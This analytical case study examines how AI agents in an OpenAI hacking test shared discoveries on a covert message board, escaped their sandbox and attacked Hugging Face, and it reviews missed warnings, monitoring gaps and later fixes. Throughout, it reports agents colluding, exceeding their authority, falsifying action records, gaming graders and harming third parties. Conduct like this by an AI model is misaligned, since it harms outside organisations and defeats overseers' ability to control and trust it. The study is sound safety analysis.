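Agents that communicate can combine rare discoveries. As an invented example, suppose that leaving a sandbox takes two separate discoveries, and that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making either one. An agent working alone makes both about once in a million runs, so the chance that any of 10,000 isolated agents gets out is about 1%. If the agents share what they find, the two discoveries can come from different agents. Among 10,000 agents both discoveries are almost certain, and every agent that reads the messages can then use them. Tests of single agents could therefore underestimate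 the risk from a group.

Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. A threat model in which every agent pursues only its own score would not include this behaviour.

The third assumption resembles a choice in the hazard analysis that Carlucci and colleagues published the month before. That analysis counted only losses to the AI company.

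### Unsolved tasks and the message board

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% came from those 198. One of these tasks was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

That ratio does not prove that the unsolved tasks caused the behaviour, since agents with easier tasks finish sooner and have less time to find a message board. But giving agents work they cannot complete produces both effects. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up, and that those allowed to reason longest were the most likely to use the board. OpenAI knew that some tasks might be impossible, because ExploitGym's creators had said so.

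Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. The 1,200 figure excludes any agents that used only the smaller boards.

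Most agents never used the main board, but most of those that did went on to attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and joined anyway. A few refused. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission.

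OpenAI's technical report says the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also check whether they had obtained the data in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

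This disagreement affects what a better threat model would have contained. A team worried about stolen answers would have kept the answers off the internet, but the agents would still have had a reason to break in.

Training had also rewarded similar methods. OpenAI had asked one agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, because the grader did not penalise how it had obtained the answer. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an essay in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it and so makes it more likely next time. These graders were test oracles, and a gap in them affected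 the agents' later behaviour as well as their scores.

### Warnings from May to July

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking whether anyone had it, and by 13 May other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

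OpenAI reconstructed these first events afterwards. People noticed the later ones as they happened.

| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the response in July were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and a way to reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
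| 5 July | The package service had failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known gaps and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |

Each response made sense for the fault as the staff understood it. Strange network activity is normal in a test of hacking, so the June alert may have looked like the test working as planned. In July, the responders dealt with a broken service and an intruder's account, and reported the flaw to the service's developer.

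The repair changed the service but not the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board existed. On 8 July, a day after the tests restarted, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service and set up a new board by a different method. AECL made a similar mistake with the Therac-25 when it redesigned a switch after the second overdose and told hospitals that the machine was far safer.

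The June response is harder to defend than the July one. By 27 June, responders had established that agents in separate runs were communicating and that the package service gave them a route to other systems, so two of the four assumptions were already false. Staff judged the alert by the damage done, which was slight. If OpenAI had written down the assumptions and a rule to stop the test on any evidence against one of them, the alert would have been enough to stop it. The leaders of the July response would also have had a reason to ask about earlier violations. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

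### Monitoring that did not cover the tests

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flagged signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI had concentrated them on coding work.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents were open about their plans. Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to falsify the records of their actions, but the agents took little interest in hiding their reasoning.

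Three things weaken the estimate. OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so it was testing them on a case they were partly designed for. The estimate also lacks a false-alarm rate, and staff soon stop paying attention to a monitor that constantly interrupts them. Finally, agents had reached the internet about three days before they breached Hugging Face, so an alert a day ahead might still have come after they left the sandbox. Even with an alert, someone would have had to stop the test, which the on-call staff had declined to do in June.

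Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July and was about a separate attack, in which agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's research network. Investigators connected the two cases the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

The safeguards on OpenAI's products might have prevented much of this. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Leaving these safeguards out was reasonable in a test of what a model can do at its worst. But the sandbox then had to contain a more dangerous agent than any customer could use, and OpenAI monitored that agent less closely than it monitored its employees' coding assistants.

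### What METR's investigators could examine

OpenAI let the three investigators work in its offices for six days over three visits. They accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Almost all the records were from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded several other subjects:

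- the earlier events in training
- the later attack on OpenAI's own network
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

The investigation therefore independently supports the account of what the agents did, but not OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed or of what its monitors would have caught.

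The investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. One automated search found falsified records of actions in 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, but it missed falsification by the agent that had founded the message board, so the true share is probably higher. All the cases they found were small trials, although more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice. They also could not question the main research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers.

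OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they note in the text, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also acknowledge that some of their wording was influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their findings. Their openness makes the report easier to trust, but it also shows how much such an investigation depends on the company's cooperation.

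### Agents' behaviour and managers' decisions

Some critics think the story of agents breaking loose distracts from the people who ran the test. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He suggested that someone who committed the same break-in would have left the statement to lawyers.

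The record contains considerable evidence for this objection. People at OpenAI trained a model for persistence, gave it tasks that might be impossible and removed its safeguards. They gave many runs the same login, ran the tests without the monitors they used elsewhere, let the test continue on 27 June and restarted it on 7 July. A different decision at several of these points would probably have prevented or shortened the break-in.

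These decisions only partly explain the agents' behavior. Nobody asked the agents to cooperate or to attack another company, and most agents in the same tests never joined the board. Engineers need to know why some did, because the same tendencies could appear even where managers make better choices. OpenAI's report contains most of the facts its critics need, but much less about who made the decisions and why. The company says it is still reviewing those processes. METR's investigators had no mandate to examine them either, so outsiders know less about the staff's reasoning than about the agents'.

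### What OpenAI changed

Some of the changes limit damage regardless of what an agent is trying to do. OpenAI removed the package service from the environment, put high-risk agents in more strongly isolated virtual machines, and restricted their network access at two independent layers. It has also blocked models from the live internet during training and testing. These measures work like the circuit that AECL added to the Therac-25, which cut off an excessive beam no matter which error had caused it. But they protect only against harms that need a network connection.

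Other changes target behaviour OpenAI now knows about. New training rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Monitors must now read the reasoning of any model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above whenever it uses tools in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June. OpenAI is also writing rules for when staff must escalate a concern, and the triggers include unauthorised coordination between separate runs.

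OpenAI accepts that future incidents may differ from this one, and it plans audits that look for kinds of misbehaviour its existing tests do not cover. In response to the incident, the company also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

By November, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all internal uses of its models that involve tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company concluded isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. In effect, OpenAI dropped the assumption behind the third row of the table, that a test cannot harm outsiders.

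### New harm categories from old records

After the incident, OpenAI searched its records of past training and testing for similar behaviour. Planning requires people to imagine a harm in advance, but such a review can add a harm to the threat model once someone recognises that it has already happened.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem. Its review also found agents that had posted material on other organisations' websites, sometimes altering information that people then had to clean up. The company had no name for this behaviour and now calls it "agent spam". *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it "falls outside traditional security categories". An agent can post on a public page without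 breaking into anything, so a reviewer who searched only for intrusions could easily have missed it.

The numbers have grown as the review has continued.

| Date in 2026 | What had come to light |
|---|---|
| 16 September | Six more incidents |
| 25 September | Agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users |
| 26 September | OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations |
| 16 October | 19 incidents on OpenAI's public list |

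*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also reports a new internal process for raising safety problems. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports the leaked images and cites sources who said that the company still did not know the full extent of the agent activity two months after its first disclosure. In August, OpenAI had reported that the Hugging Face incident did not affect customer data, but that finding did not cover the other incidents.

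The figure for notified organisations is a minimum. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* reports that it covers only notices sent by 26 September. The public list contains far fewer incidents than there are notified organisations, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

Forlini describes the four cases that OpenAI added in October. In one, a model questioned in its reasoning whether getting past a government website's access controls was ethical, then did so and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag how the model had obtained them. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it. All four happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of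 them until August or September.

Other companies searched their records too, and Anthropic found that its models had entered real outside systems during tests. According to *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026), Anthropic blamed failures in the test environment, while security experts thought the larger lesson was that organisations need stronger controls on access and operations. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in September. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Meta has made a similar admission. Several developers had therefore relied on tests that could reach real systems, so the failure looks less like one company's carelessness.

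Outsiders have found some of the activity independently. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours searching public data for traces of OpenAI's agents. They found activity from March to September that targeted the Australian government and other organisations. The agents seem to have started with ordinary research questions, such as requests for health statistics, and looked for ways around their restrictions when they could not get the data. A threat model that covered only hacking tests would have missed these cases.

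Their work also shows the limits of this kind of review. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data. Investigators can also miss a harm that is in the records if they do not recognise it as harmful. OpenAI tuned its monitors to the behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, which helps them find similar cases but makes them less likely to find unfamiliar ones.

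Comparing independent searches could give a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, records that researchers at Parse published their own reconstruction of the agents' activity on 25 September, and that OpenAI said the findings were consistent with what it was already investigating. That suggests a large overlap. The capture–recapture formula could estimate the total number of cases from the number on each list and the number on both, although the estimate would probably be too low.

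The most recent incident on OpenAI's list happened on 6 October, after most of the new controls were in place. A model that OpenAI uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the case within ten days, whereas most of the May and June incidents took months to become known.
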